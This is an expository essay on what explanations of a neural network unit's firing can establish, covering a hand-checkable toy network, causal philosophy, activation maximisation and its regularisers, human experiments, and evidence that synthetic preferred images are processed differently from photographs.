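# What explanations of why a neural network unit fired can and cannot establish

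## What the question "why did this unit fire?" can mean

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "tiger", by passing numbers through many simple arithmetic components. Engineers write a short training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until most of the outputs are right, so nobody writes the rules for recognising a tiger. Interpretability is the study of what the trained network does inside. In one of its older lines of work, researchers take a single component, called a unit, and ask why it produced a large number on some input.

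Researchers use "explaining why a unit fired" to describe several procedures: searching for the inputs that excite the unit most, mapping which parts of one input raised its output, and changing something and observing the effect. Much of the confusion in the field comes from interpreting the result of one procedure as if it came from another.

### Units, activations, gradients and logits

A unit takes in numbers from other units and outputs one number, its activation. In an example from Feucht and Bau (2024), *Neuron Interpretation*, a unit receives three activations, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its weights for them are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.666. A function called ReLU then turns any negative total into zero and leaves other totals unchanged, so the unit's activation is 0.666. Another unit in the same example has large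 negative weights, so its total is about −3 and its activation is 0. Most units also add a fixed number, the bias, to the total, which sets how much input they need before their activation rises above zero. A unit "fires" when its activation is high.

Units that work side by side on the same incoming numbers form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Image networks run the same detector, or channel, at every position in the picture, so one channel yields a grid of activations. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about whether "neuron" means the channel or one position in its grid. Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a channel averaged over positions, since each gives a single number for an input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any single-number function of the input, including weighted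 combinations of neurons.

A gradient is the rate at which one number in the network changes when another changes very slightly and the rest stay fixed. If brightening a pixel by a tiny amount raises an activation by three times that amount, the gradient is 3.

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. In the Distill article *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe logits as the evidence for each class, which a further function converts into probabilities. They point out that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to lower the evidence for the other classes. So the question of why the network gave "tiger" a high probability is partly about why other classes, such as "zebra", got low logits.

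### A network small enough to check by hand

The following toy network has two inputs. The number s measures how striped a thing is and r how round it is, and both run from 0 to 1. There are two units:

h = ReLU(2s + r − 1)

g = ReLU(2s − 1)

The logit for "tiger" is h + g, and the network outputs "tiger" when that sum is at least 1.

| Input | s | r | h | g | h + g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
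| Input A: full stripes, nothing round | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | tiger |
| Round stripes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | tiger |
| Faintly striped ball | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | tiger |
| Plain ball | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tiger |

Unit h reaches its highest possible value, 2, when the input is round and striped. This is its preferred input, which activation maximisation (a gradient-guided search for the input that maximises an activation) would find. Someone who saw only this result would reasonably label h a detector of striped balls.

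Input A contains nothing round, yet h fires at 1. The label is therefore wrong about this firing, even though the search that produced the label contained no error. The faintly striped ball also brings h to 1, but there roundness is half the cause, and flattening the ball drops h to 0. We cannot distinguish these two cases from the activation alone.

### Three questions behind one wording

"Why did h fire?" can be a request for any of the following.

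- How does h's activation vary over the whole range of inputs? This is its selectivity.
- What in input A brought h to 1?
- What did h's activation of 1 contribute to the output "tiger"?

All three questions have exact answers for the toy network. The answer about selectivity is that h's output is above zero whenever 2s + r exceeds 1, which covers three quarters of all possible combinations. Stripes count for twice as much as roundness, and roundness without any stripes is never enough. On input A, the stripes made h fire. h contributed 1 of the 2 points in the logit and g contributed the other, but one point is enough, so the network would have output "tiger" without h. On the faintly striped ball, the same activation of h contributed the only point. A researcher can therefore know what drove a unit without knowing what the unit then did, and vice versa.

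Olah and colleagues drew the best-known distinction here, between feature visualisation and attribution. Feature visualisation generates examples that show what excites a network or some part of it. Attribution studies which part of a given example is responsible for an activation. These terms were still unsettled in 2017, and Olah and colleagues note that some of the literature used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. They also said that visualisation by itself would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

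Their division has two parts and the list above has three, because attribution can run from the input to a unit or from a unit to the output. A follow-up article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), uses attribution in both directions. Its method multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit. On input A this credits h and g with 1 × 1 = 1 each. The article separates three things one might summarise about a network on a given image: what it detected (the activations), what would change its behaviour (the gradients) and what caused its present behaviour (the attributions). Input A shows how the last two differ. The gradient of h with respect to roundness is 1, so adding some roundness would raise h. But A has no roundness, so roundness contributed 0 × 1 = 0 to h. The article concedes that there was no clearly right way to do attribution.

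A unit's preferred input also leaves out nearly everything about its selectivity. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of most explanations of units as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, covering both the inputs that raise the activation and those that do not. A preferred input is a single point on that function.

### General claims and single cases

Philosophers' distinction between general and singular causal claims fits this closely. In *Singular and General Causal Relations*, Glennan (2009) gives as examples the general claim that heating butter melts it and the singular claim that the heat he applied in his kitchen the previous evening melted that particular butter.

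A general causal claim can be true when the matching claim about a particular case is not, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives some examples. If you reach for your cigarettes, knock over an ink bottle and stain the carpet, your reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not generally cause stains. Similarly, a golfer's ball may bounce into the hole because it hit a tree, although hitting trees does not generally have that effect. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, even though nobody has ever drunk one, so a general claim can be true without any instances. In the toy network, "roundness raises h" is true as a general claim, but "roundness raised h on input A" is false.

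Which kind of claim is more basic is a matter of dispute. Some philosophers take general claims to be generalisations over single cases, others think single cases hold in virtue of general laws, and Ellery Eells held that neither is more fundamental. The dispute matters less for networks than one might expect, because the same equations run on every input. Put A's values into the formula for h and the singular fact drops out. The trouble begins when someone swaps the formula for a summary of it, such as a preferred image or a one-word label, and then reads the singular fact off the summary. (The golf shot breaks no law of mechanics either. It only breaks a rule of thumb about trees.)

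### Woodward's account: what would have been different

Jim Woodward's theory of explanation is useful for working out what would establish a singular claim about a unit, because it ties explanation to the results of possible experiments. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, gives the example of the electric field around a long charged wire. The textbook formula makes the field proportional to the charge per unit of length and inversely proportional to the distance from the wire. Besides predicting the actual field, the formula shows how the field would change with more charge or at a greater distance, and that it would be the same whether the wire were copper or iron. Woodward claims that the formula is explanatory because it lets us answer these "what if things had been different?" questions.

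According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, explaining why a quantity has its value requires the actual value of the cause and a generalisation that still holds when someone manipulates the cause. The outcome must follow from these two, and the generalisation must also show how the outcome would change if the cause had other values. For h on input A, the generalisation is the formula, the values are s = 1 and r = 0, and the outcome is 1. If s had been 0.75, h would have been 0.5.

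A barometer falls before a storm because low pressure causes both, but turning the needle by hand doesn't bring a storm. Woodward therefore requires the manipulation to be an intervention, which is a change to one variable, from outside, that can affect the outcome only through that variable.

The toy network shows two easy ways to miss this standard. Units h and g both rise with stripes, so their activations are correlated across images, much as the barometer and the weather are, but forcing h to 0 does not change g. Painting out the stripes to test what h contributed to "tiger" makes the label disappear, but it also changes g, so the result does not isolate h. The proper test is to set h directly while holding g at its value on A. The most common version of this is called ablation, in which researchers set the unit's activation to zero, or to its average, and run the rest of the network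 as before.

A generalisation also holds only within some range. A spring obeys Hooke's law until someone stretches it too far. Similarly, h rises by 2 for each increase of 1 in s only while 2s + r is above 1. An experimenter who used images with nothing round in them and varied s between 0 and 0.4 would find that h stays at 0, and might conclude that stripes have no effect on it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies a related scheme, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", to language models. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. That h tends to be high on tiger pictures is an association. Ablating h over a set of pictures and counting how often the label changes measures the effect of an intervention. Whether ablating h would have changed the label on input A is a counterfactual question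 about one case. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next, and the paper argues that published work often ignores this by reporting associations in causal language.

They also hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That is clearly too pessimistic for the toy network, where we can run A again with h set to 0 and observe the result. The same rerun is possible on a real network, and they accept that a successful one supports a claim about that single run. Their concern is stronger when the experimenter has to identify what was changed. In the toy network, s stands for stripes by definition, but in a real network someone has to show that the manipulated number stands for stripes rather than something that usually accompanies them. They give the example of sentiment and topic in text, which analysis of the data cannot distinguish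 if the two always vary together in it.

### Rather than what?

A "why" question usually implies a contrast that it doesn't state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Susan, who steals a bike from a shop so secure that she would be arrested for stealing anything. Stealing the bike rather than buying it caused her arrest, but stealing the bike rather than the canoe did not, since she would have been arrested either way. Jonathan Schaffer proposes that causal claims therefore have four places instead of two: a cause, an alternative to that cause, an effect, and an alternative to that effect.

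The answer for input A also depends on the contrast. h is at 1 rather than 0 because A has stripes, and at 1 rather than 2 because nothing in A is round. Roundness is therefore part of the second explanation, as a missing feature that would have raised the activation. Some philosophers deny that absences cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes that accounts like Woodward's do count them as causes, since changing whether the gardener waters the plant changes whether it dies. In a network the issue hardly arises, because an absence is just the value 0. The preferred input supports the claim that h would have been higher with a round shape, but not the claim that h fired because of one.

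What h explains about the output also depends on the contrast. It explains why the logit is 2 rather than 1, but not, on its own, why the output is "tiger" rather than "not tiger". Many attribution methods set the contrast by using a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image, and their scores are relative to that baseline.

In a given setting, a factor is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and sufficient if putting it in place ensures the outcome. On input A, the stripes are both necessary and sufficient for h to fire, because the activation is 0 at s = 0 and at least 1 at s = 1 for any r. On the faintly striped ball, stripes and roundness are each necessary, but neither is sufficient at its present strength without the other.

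On input A, an activation of 1 in h is sufficient for the label "tiger", because it meets the threshold even with g at 0. It is not necessary, because g meets the threshold as well. Someone who ablates h and finds the label unchanged would be wrong to conclude that h played no part, even though the experiment is sound. Woodward limited his 1997 paper to explaining general facts, such as regularities and averages, to avoid single events with backup or duplicate causes. Later versions of his approach handle such events by combining an intervention on the suspected cause with others that hold selected variables fixed.

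### Every weight, and still no explanation

It may seem odd that explaining why a unit fired is hard, since researchers can see every connection strength and every activation in the network. Neuroscientists would like to have the same data about brains. Anyone can repeat the full calculation that led to a given firing.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well. After training, the weights and elementary operations give a complete description of the network. Yet Lillicrap and Kording argue that nobody can say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog, except by pointing to those weights and operations.

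In the toy network, the complete calculation does explain why h fired on A. "Two times 1, plus 0, minus 1, makes 1" works as an explanation because it is short and its terms, stripes and roundness, already mean something to the reader. A real image network starts instead from the colour values of pixels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the tens of thousands of neurons in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, as too much information. Even at the coarser level of channels, a person would need hours to go through the many channels that each have a slight effect on one output.

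The weights arguably meet Woodward's standard better than any summary does, because anyone who has them can answer every what-if question by changing the input and running the network again. This is also why experiments on networks are possible. But each run gives the answer to only one question. The formula for the wire shows at a glance that the metal is irrelevant, whereas a reader given a list of weights has to find out by trial which of a vast number of changes would have made no difference.

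So a usable explanation has to leave out detail. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) compares this with fluid dynamics, where equations for flow succeed while ignoring individual particles, and concludes that a model's parameters and activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining it. They do seem insufficient, but whether they are necessary depends on the question. The toy network outputs "tiger" exactly when 4s + r is at least 3. This short rule is correct for every possible input and contains neither h nor g. It is enough for predicting the label, but it can't explain why h fired or whether h mattered, since a network with quite different units could follow the same rule.

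*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) says that no trained network is guaranteed to have a satisfying description, but that it seems reasonable to expect one shorter than the full list of weights and activities. Further experiments can then test whether that description is correct. A preferred image is a drastic compression of this kind. For h, it shows that roundness helps but omits that stripes are enough.

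## A unit for dog fur, and the images made to excite it most

GoogLeNet learned its classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Feature Visualization* uses one of GoogLeNet's units, number 143 in the middle layer mixed4a, to show how a single image made to excite a unit most can mislead. The image contains eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might infer that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads.

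Olah and colleagues then searched for several images at once, with a reward for making them differ. Some of the results have no eyes, and in one the edges curve upwards, but all have a furry texture. ImageNet photographs that activate the unit broadly confirm this second guess, but one shows a spoon, whose colour and texture are close enough to those of dog fur for the unit to fire.

"Fur" is a better label than "dog's head", but it is still wrong for the spoon. "Texture and colour like dog fur" covers every image so far, but it doesn't specify whether the colour, the texture or both made the unit fire on the photograph of the spoon.

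A broader label does not help with unit 55 in mixed4e, a later layer. Images optimised to excite it while differing from one another show cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, so someone who knows only that the unit fired can't tell whether the picture contained an animal. Another unit in the same article responds to many kinds of ball, which are varied but still fit one idea. Nobody has offered an idea that covers both foxes and cars, and Olah and colleagues concluded that single neurons are not necessarily the right pieces for understanding a network.

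### Climbing towards a preferred image

The method follows an earlier approach in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues turned the search for such stimuli into an optimisation problem, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) recount in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Hubel and Wiesel had to guess which pictures to try, but with an artificial network researchers can use the gradient to work out how to change a picture so that the unit fires more strongly.

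Write x for the image and a(x) for the unit's activation. The aim is to find the x that makes a(x) as large as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The basic search goes as follows:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction of its gradient: new x = x + ε · ∂a/∂x, where ε is the step size.
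4. Repeat until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps has passed.

In the toy network from the previous section, suppose the search for unit h starts at s = 0.3 and r = 0.6, where h is 0.2. The gradient is 2 for stripes and 1 for roundness. With a step size of 0.1, the next point is s = 0.5 and r = 0.7, and h rises to 0.7. After four steps, s and r have both reached their limit of 1, and h is at its maximum of 2. A search that starts at s = 0.1 and r = 0.2 never moves, because h is constant at zero around that point, so the gradient is zero.

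Real networks have many local peaks, so the search guarantees only that small changes to the final image won't excite the unit more. Nguyen and colleagues report that runs starting from different noise images still often produce similar-looking results. This makes the method repeatable, but also makes rerunning it a poor way to find what else excites the unit.

The researcher also has to choose what to maximise. It can be a neuron at one position in the picture, a whole channel, every channel in a layer (which produces the "DeepDream" images) or the logit for a class. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximise a channel. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" as well, because the two animals look similar, so it may not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest unit. Maximising the class probability favours distinctive features, but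 several research groups got worse pictures that way, perhaps because the probability is harder to optimise.

### Noise, and the constraints that remove it

The search as described produces something like television static. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that no person would recognise as anything, but that CaffeNet, an early image classifier, labels "bell pepper". If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus instead, it can change the image almost imperceptibly and get the label "ostrich". Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the static, but they trace part of it to the stages where a network shrinks its grid of positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

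Static is a valid result of the search, because it does make the unit fire. Researchers reject it because networks rarely receive such inputs in use and because people learn little from looking at it. They therefore maximise a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty for images that look wrong. The penalty, or any other rule that steers the search towards acceptable images, is called a regulariser.

A regulariser changes the preferred image even when the unit stays the same. If we add the penalty s² + r² to the search for h, a simple version of one that researchers often apply to pixel values, the best point becomes s = 1 and r = 0.5. The preferred image changes from a striped ball to a half-round striped object, but we learn nothing about h from this change.

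*Feature Visualization* sorts the regularisers of the time into three families.

Frequency penalties reduce differences between neighbouring pixels, either by penalising them directly or by blurring the image slightly at each step. They remove static but also suppress real edges. Using them assumes that the unit responds most to smooth images, which is a substantial assumption for a unit that responds to fur, because fur is full of fine edges.

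Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the changes can build up. In 2017 Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%. This assumes that the unit does not depend on exact placement, which is plausible for most units in an image classifier.

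Learned priors use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. In one version, by Nguyen and colleagues, a generator network turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels. The images look much better, but a dog's eyes may appear in them either because the unit responds to eyes or because the generator adds eyes wherever it produces fur.

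Some constraints nearly determine the answer to the question under study. Early preferred images for "bell pepper" showed scattered pieces of pepper, and Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network had ever learned the whole vegetable or only its shiny green skin. Several groups then added rules that favour one coherent object, for instance by concentrating the changes near the centre. Because these rules favour a whole pepper, its appearance in the image can't show whether the network needs one.

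Olah and colleagues also had the search adjust waves of different frequencies instead of single pixels, and corrected for how colours tend to occur together in the training photographs. These changes don't alter how images rank by activation, but they affect which peak the search reaches. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether to count them as a regulariser.

Dropping all the constraints would not give a neutral picture either. Nguyen and colleagues show that the search can be interpreted as sampling images from a probability distribution. One part of each step moves towards images that excite the unit, and another towards images that the researcher considers likely. Leaving out the second part means treating all possible images as equally likely, and nearly all of them look like static.

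Some critics therefore call the method over-engineered. They object that researchers adjust the objective and the constraints until the pictures look intelligible, then cite the pictures as evidence that the units are intelligible. I think they are right that a clear picture doesn't prove this, but the constraints don't fully determine the picture. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the preferred images came out in the swapped colours, even though the generator was meant to produce realistic photographs. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes another useful control, preferred images for a network with random weights, to confirm that the patterns in the other images come from training. Checks like these show that the network contributes to the picture, but not whether a particular detail, such as the eyes, came from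 the network.

The reward for variety that corrected unit 143's label is another such constraint. For each image, Olah and colleagues recorded how strongly every pair of channels in a layer fired together across the picture, which roughly captures its style, and penalised pairs of images whose records were similar. They warn that this pressure to differ can make unrelated things appear, such as eyes. The images for unit 143 that lack eyes are therefore more informative than those that have them, because a high activation without eyes shows that eyes are not necessary, while eyes in an image may be a by-product of the reward.

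### Does the search separate causes from correlates?

Olah and colleagues made a strong claim for synthesising images rather than collecting photographs. They wrote that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) repeats this almost word for word as a description of the method.

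If a unit fires on a photograph of a bird on a branch, neither that photograph nor a hundred similar ones can show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. An unconstrained search for the image that excites the unit most follows the gradient, which measures how the unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. If an object has no effect on the unit, the gradient for its pixels is zero, so nothing pushes the search to add that object to the image.

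Nguyen and colleagues describe a case where this worked. They searched for synthetic images that would make a captioning network write that a bird is sitting on a branch, and got branches with no birds. This suggested that the network would mention a bird even when an image showed only a branch. To test that hypothesis, they used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the caption still mentioned a bird.

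I don't think the general claim holds up, though. The constraints bring correlates back in, because a generator trained on photographs has learned that eyes and fur go together. In its chart of regularisers, the 2017 article notes that strong ones give realistic examples at the risk of misleading correlations. A researcher can therefore avoid these correlations only by accepting static instead of a readable picture.

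The search also changes every pixel at once, so the viewer has to guess which parts of the finished image matter. The "dog's head" reading of unit 143 was such a guess. Erasing the eyes from the preferred image and measuring the activation again would have tested it directly.

Even a perfect separation would identify only what *can* raise a unit's activation, as roundness can for h, not what raised it on a particular photograph.

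### Two experiments with people

For three years, the case for preferred images was mostly that they looked informative. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learned from these images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

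The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the 2017 method, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 92% of the time with ordinary photographs from ImageNet, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. They were also more confident with the photographs and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with 91% correct for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not score significantly higher on units picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones.

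One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations mostly concern how networks behave on natural inputs. That seems fair, but participants can do the task without knowing what makes the unit fire. Suppose a unit responds to aeroplanes and the photographs all show aeroplanes in the sky. A participant who looks for sky will usually choose correctly.

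In response to comments from reviewers and audiences, the same group designed a test that involves an intervention. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of photographs that strongly activate a unit. They covered part of each copy with a 90-by-90-pixel square in the average colour of what it hid. The square sat where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly.

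The study recruited 323 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform and assigned 50 to each of five conditions in the main experiment. One group saw nine images made to excite the unit most, another saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth group saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the last group saw no reference images.

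| What people had to go on | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Preferred images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, mixed set or blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Fixed rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Fixed rule: cover the region with less contrast | 63% |

The score for preferred images is a range because the paper's abstract gives 68% and its results section gives 67%. Preferred images helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. The two fixed rules use no information about the unit, yet they scored within about five points of people who had seen its preferred images. Participants' carelessness is unlikely to explain these results, since the study's two first authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd.

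The study did not find an advantage, but the margins of about four points leave room for a modest one. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that a square of fixed size often can't cover exactly the part that matters. Performance differed greatly between some units. People did well on one that apparently responds to yellow and black, but scored below chance on another. The images might also contain causal information that people can't extract.

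Still, the task is close to asking what in a given photograph made a unit fire. Knowing the unit's preferred images raised people's accuracy from 60% to 68% when they had only two squares to choose between, and those squares were chosen because their effects differed most. I expect people would find it harder to identify the cause with no options to choose from.

### Below the peak

Both experiments used photographs from the extremes of a unit's range. A unit's activation is usually moderate, and Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, asked how much these moderate activations matter. They ablated the channels of ResNet-50, a later image classifier, one at a time by setting each channel's activation to zero. For each image in ImageNet's validation set, they measured how the ablation changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how wrong its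 probabilities are. They averaged the two changes to get the unit's impact on that image, then ranked the images by the unit's activation.

| Images, from the highest activation down | Share of the unit's total impact | Same, last group of layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

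An image among the top 15 has between eight and nine times the impact of an average one, but together the 15 account for only about a quarter of one per cent of the unit's effect on the network's outputs. A description based on a unit's highest activations can therefore be accurate and still leave out nearly all of what the unit does.

This matters more because some units respond to different things at moderate and high activations. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dog-like animals. If it fires moderately on a photograph of a husky indoors, its preferred image would suggest snow, and an observer might conclude that the network had mistaken something in the room for snow. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had already found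 that the best label for a unit changes with the range of activations used to choose it.

The exact percentages depend on setting activations to zero. A unit with the same moderate activation on every image is counted as having an impact on all of them, even though its activation carries no information about the picture. Replacing the activation with its average instead would probably shift some of the measured impact back towards the extreme activations, but I doubt the shift would be large enough to justify a method that looks at 15 images out of 50,000.

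### Newer pictures

Researchers have continued to improve preferred images since these studies. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations caused by reference photographs instead of maximising the activation. It uses about 50 references, such as pictures of a class or patches that excite a unit, and adjusts a noise image until the activations it causes in several layers have the same distribution as those the references cause. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit being studied. Without this weighting, grass can appear in the image for a unit that responds to birds' beaks, because grass and beaks often appear together.

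VITAL's images are much easier to recognize. Among images generated from ResNet-50, a separate model that matches images to text named the correct class for 67% of VITAL's and 13% of those from MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each spatial frequency to that of a typical photograph. The same model named the correct class for 69% of real photographs.

Görgün and colleagues criticise generator networks because nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study. Their reference photographs seem open to the same criticism. When they corrupted some of the references, the 67% fell to as low as 47%. In the supplement to *VITAL*, they also acknowledge a trade-off between readability and faithfulness for classes. Pictures of the mushroom class "agaric" made with relevance weights show mainly the cap and the colour of the spores, which the classifier apparently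 uses, while people would prefer to see the stem as well.

The same supplement compares synthetic images with the 50 real photographs that most excite each of 90 units inside ResNet-50. A synthetic image from MACO excited the unit more than a real photograph did only about 26% of the time, and one from a method close to that of 2017 did so about 31% of the time. For the newer method, VITAL, the figure was 56%. If these figures hold, images built to maximise a unit's activation often excite it less than photographs already in the dataset. A competing group chose the settings, so they may not show the older methods at their best.

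Other recent work applies activation maximisation to learned features, which are directions in a network's activations that an auxiliary model has picked out as meaningful. This may help with mixed units such as number 55, but the images are still shaped by constraints. *SALVE* (2025) uses random transformations and the familiar penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) adds a penalty that promotes dark backgrounds in its synthetic images of cells. That may well suit the data, but it means the dark background is not a finding about the feature. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases, and proposes a method called EnergyDPS to avoid them.

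A better picture of what excites a unit most still doesn't explain why it fired on a particular input, and some researchers have tried to connect the two. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) identifies the neurons that contributed to a particular prediction, then uses MACO to make an image that maximises their combined activation. The neurons are selected for that prediction, but the image shows only what would excite them most.

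*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from the photograph instead of from noise, so the result stays closer to the photograph. A penalty keeps the activations in an early layer near their original values, so the search exaggerates details already present rather than adding new ones everywhere. The method is meant to show both where a unit responds and what it responds to. The paper also reports that the network processes these images much as it processes photographs.

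The paper gives a good warning about its own method. Starting from a photograph of an iguana, the search can raise the logit for "school bus", even though that is among the classes the photograph suppresses most. The altered image might persuade someone that the network had seen something bus-like in the iguana. Conversely, a photograph that already excites a unit as much as possible would not change. The search shows only which changes to a given photograph would raise the activation. The paper's remedy is to add an attribution map and show the changes only in regions the map marks as important, so the explanation of why the unit fired on that photograph comes from the map and depends on its accuracy.

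Someone could test directly why unit 143 fired on the spoon by editing the photograph, without making a synthetic image. They could recolour the spoon in one copy while keeping its texture, smooth the texture in another while keeping the colour, and record the activation for each. If only the recolouring lowers the activation much, the colour made the unit fire on that photograph. If either change alone brings it close to zero, both colour and texture were necessary, as stripes and roundness were for the faintly striped ball. The edits would need some care, since smoothing a surface also changes its shading.

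## Whether preferred images are processed like photographs

Recolouring the spoon leaves most of the photograph unchanged, so the network probably processes both versions in much the same way. Using a unit's preferred image to explain why it fired on a photograph also assumes that the network processes the two images similarly. If the synthetic image excites the unit through different intermediate units, it is poor evidence about why the unit fired on the photograph.

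In the toy network, we can't tell from the logit alone how much h and g each contributed. The faintly striped ball gets a "tiger" logit of 1, all of it from h. An object with s = 0.75 and no roundness also gets a logit of 1, but half comes from h and half from g.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared the routes that photographs and preferred images take through Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They also proved that a function's highest and lowest points reveal little about the rest of it.

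### Comparing activations layer by layer

To make the comparison for a unit in the middle of the network, a researcher must first interpret the unit to decide which photographs its preferred image is supposed to explain. For unit 143, these could be photographs of dogs' heads, of fur or of spoons. Training assigns each unit in the last layer a class, so photographs of cats are the right comparison for a "cat" unit. Geirhos and colleagues expected different photographs of cats to activate some of the same units, since all cats have paws, and they expected a good preferred image for "cat" to activate those units too.

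The researchers picked ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random and made ten preferred images for each, using the 2017 method. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, excluding those the network misclassified. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes in this set alone would have taken about 1,800 years, because the network has 138 layers and sublayers, and the largest of these produces 802,816 activations per image.

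For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each image's activations by size and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Even unrelated photographs may have something in common, so the raw correlation is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it with two reference values:

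score = (P − D) / (S − D)

P is the average correlation between preferred images and photographs of the same class, S is the average for two photographs of the same class, and D is the average for photographs of different classes. With hypothetical values of 0.21 for P, 0.30 for S and 0.20 for D, the score is (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20), or 0.1. A score of 1 means preferred images correlate with photographs of their class as strongly as those photographs correlate with each other, while a score of 0 means they correlate no more strongly than photographs of different classes do.

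The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, a photograph of a cat produced activations no more similar to those for the preferred image of "cat" than to those for a photograph of a pizza. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

A low score in the earliest layers may not matter, since a picture can show a cat without having the same edges and colours as a photograph of one. But the scores were also low in layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. The rise in later layers is limited evidence that the images are processed alike. The search maximised an activation in the last layer, so some agreement near the end is to be expected, and different activations in earlier layers can produce similar ones in a late layer, as in the toy network.

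### Possible innocent explanations

A reviewer asked whether preferred images score low simply because they are unlike the network's training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the reference values with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than preferred images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

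So a moderate difference from the training data doesn't explain the result. Preferred images may still differ from photographs far more than NINCO does, and a small classifier that the group trained could tell preferred images from photographs 99.5% of the time. But even if that explained the result, it would not justify using the method, which is meant to explain what the network does with ordinary images.

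Another objection is that the measure counts every activation in a layer equally, whether or not it affects the class's logit. A photograph of a cat on a sofa activates units that respond to sofas, so a preferred image without a sofa scores as less similar. This could penalise the most useful images. Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic images of branches, for example, were informative because they contained no birds.

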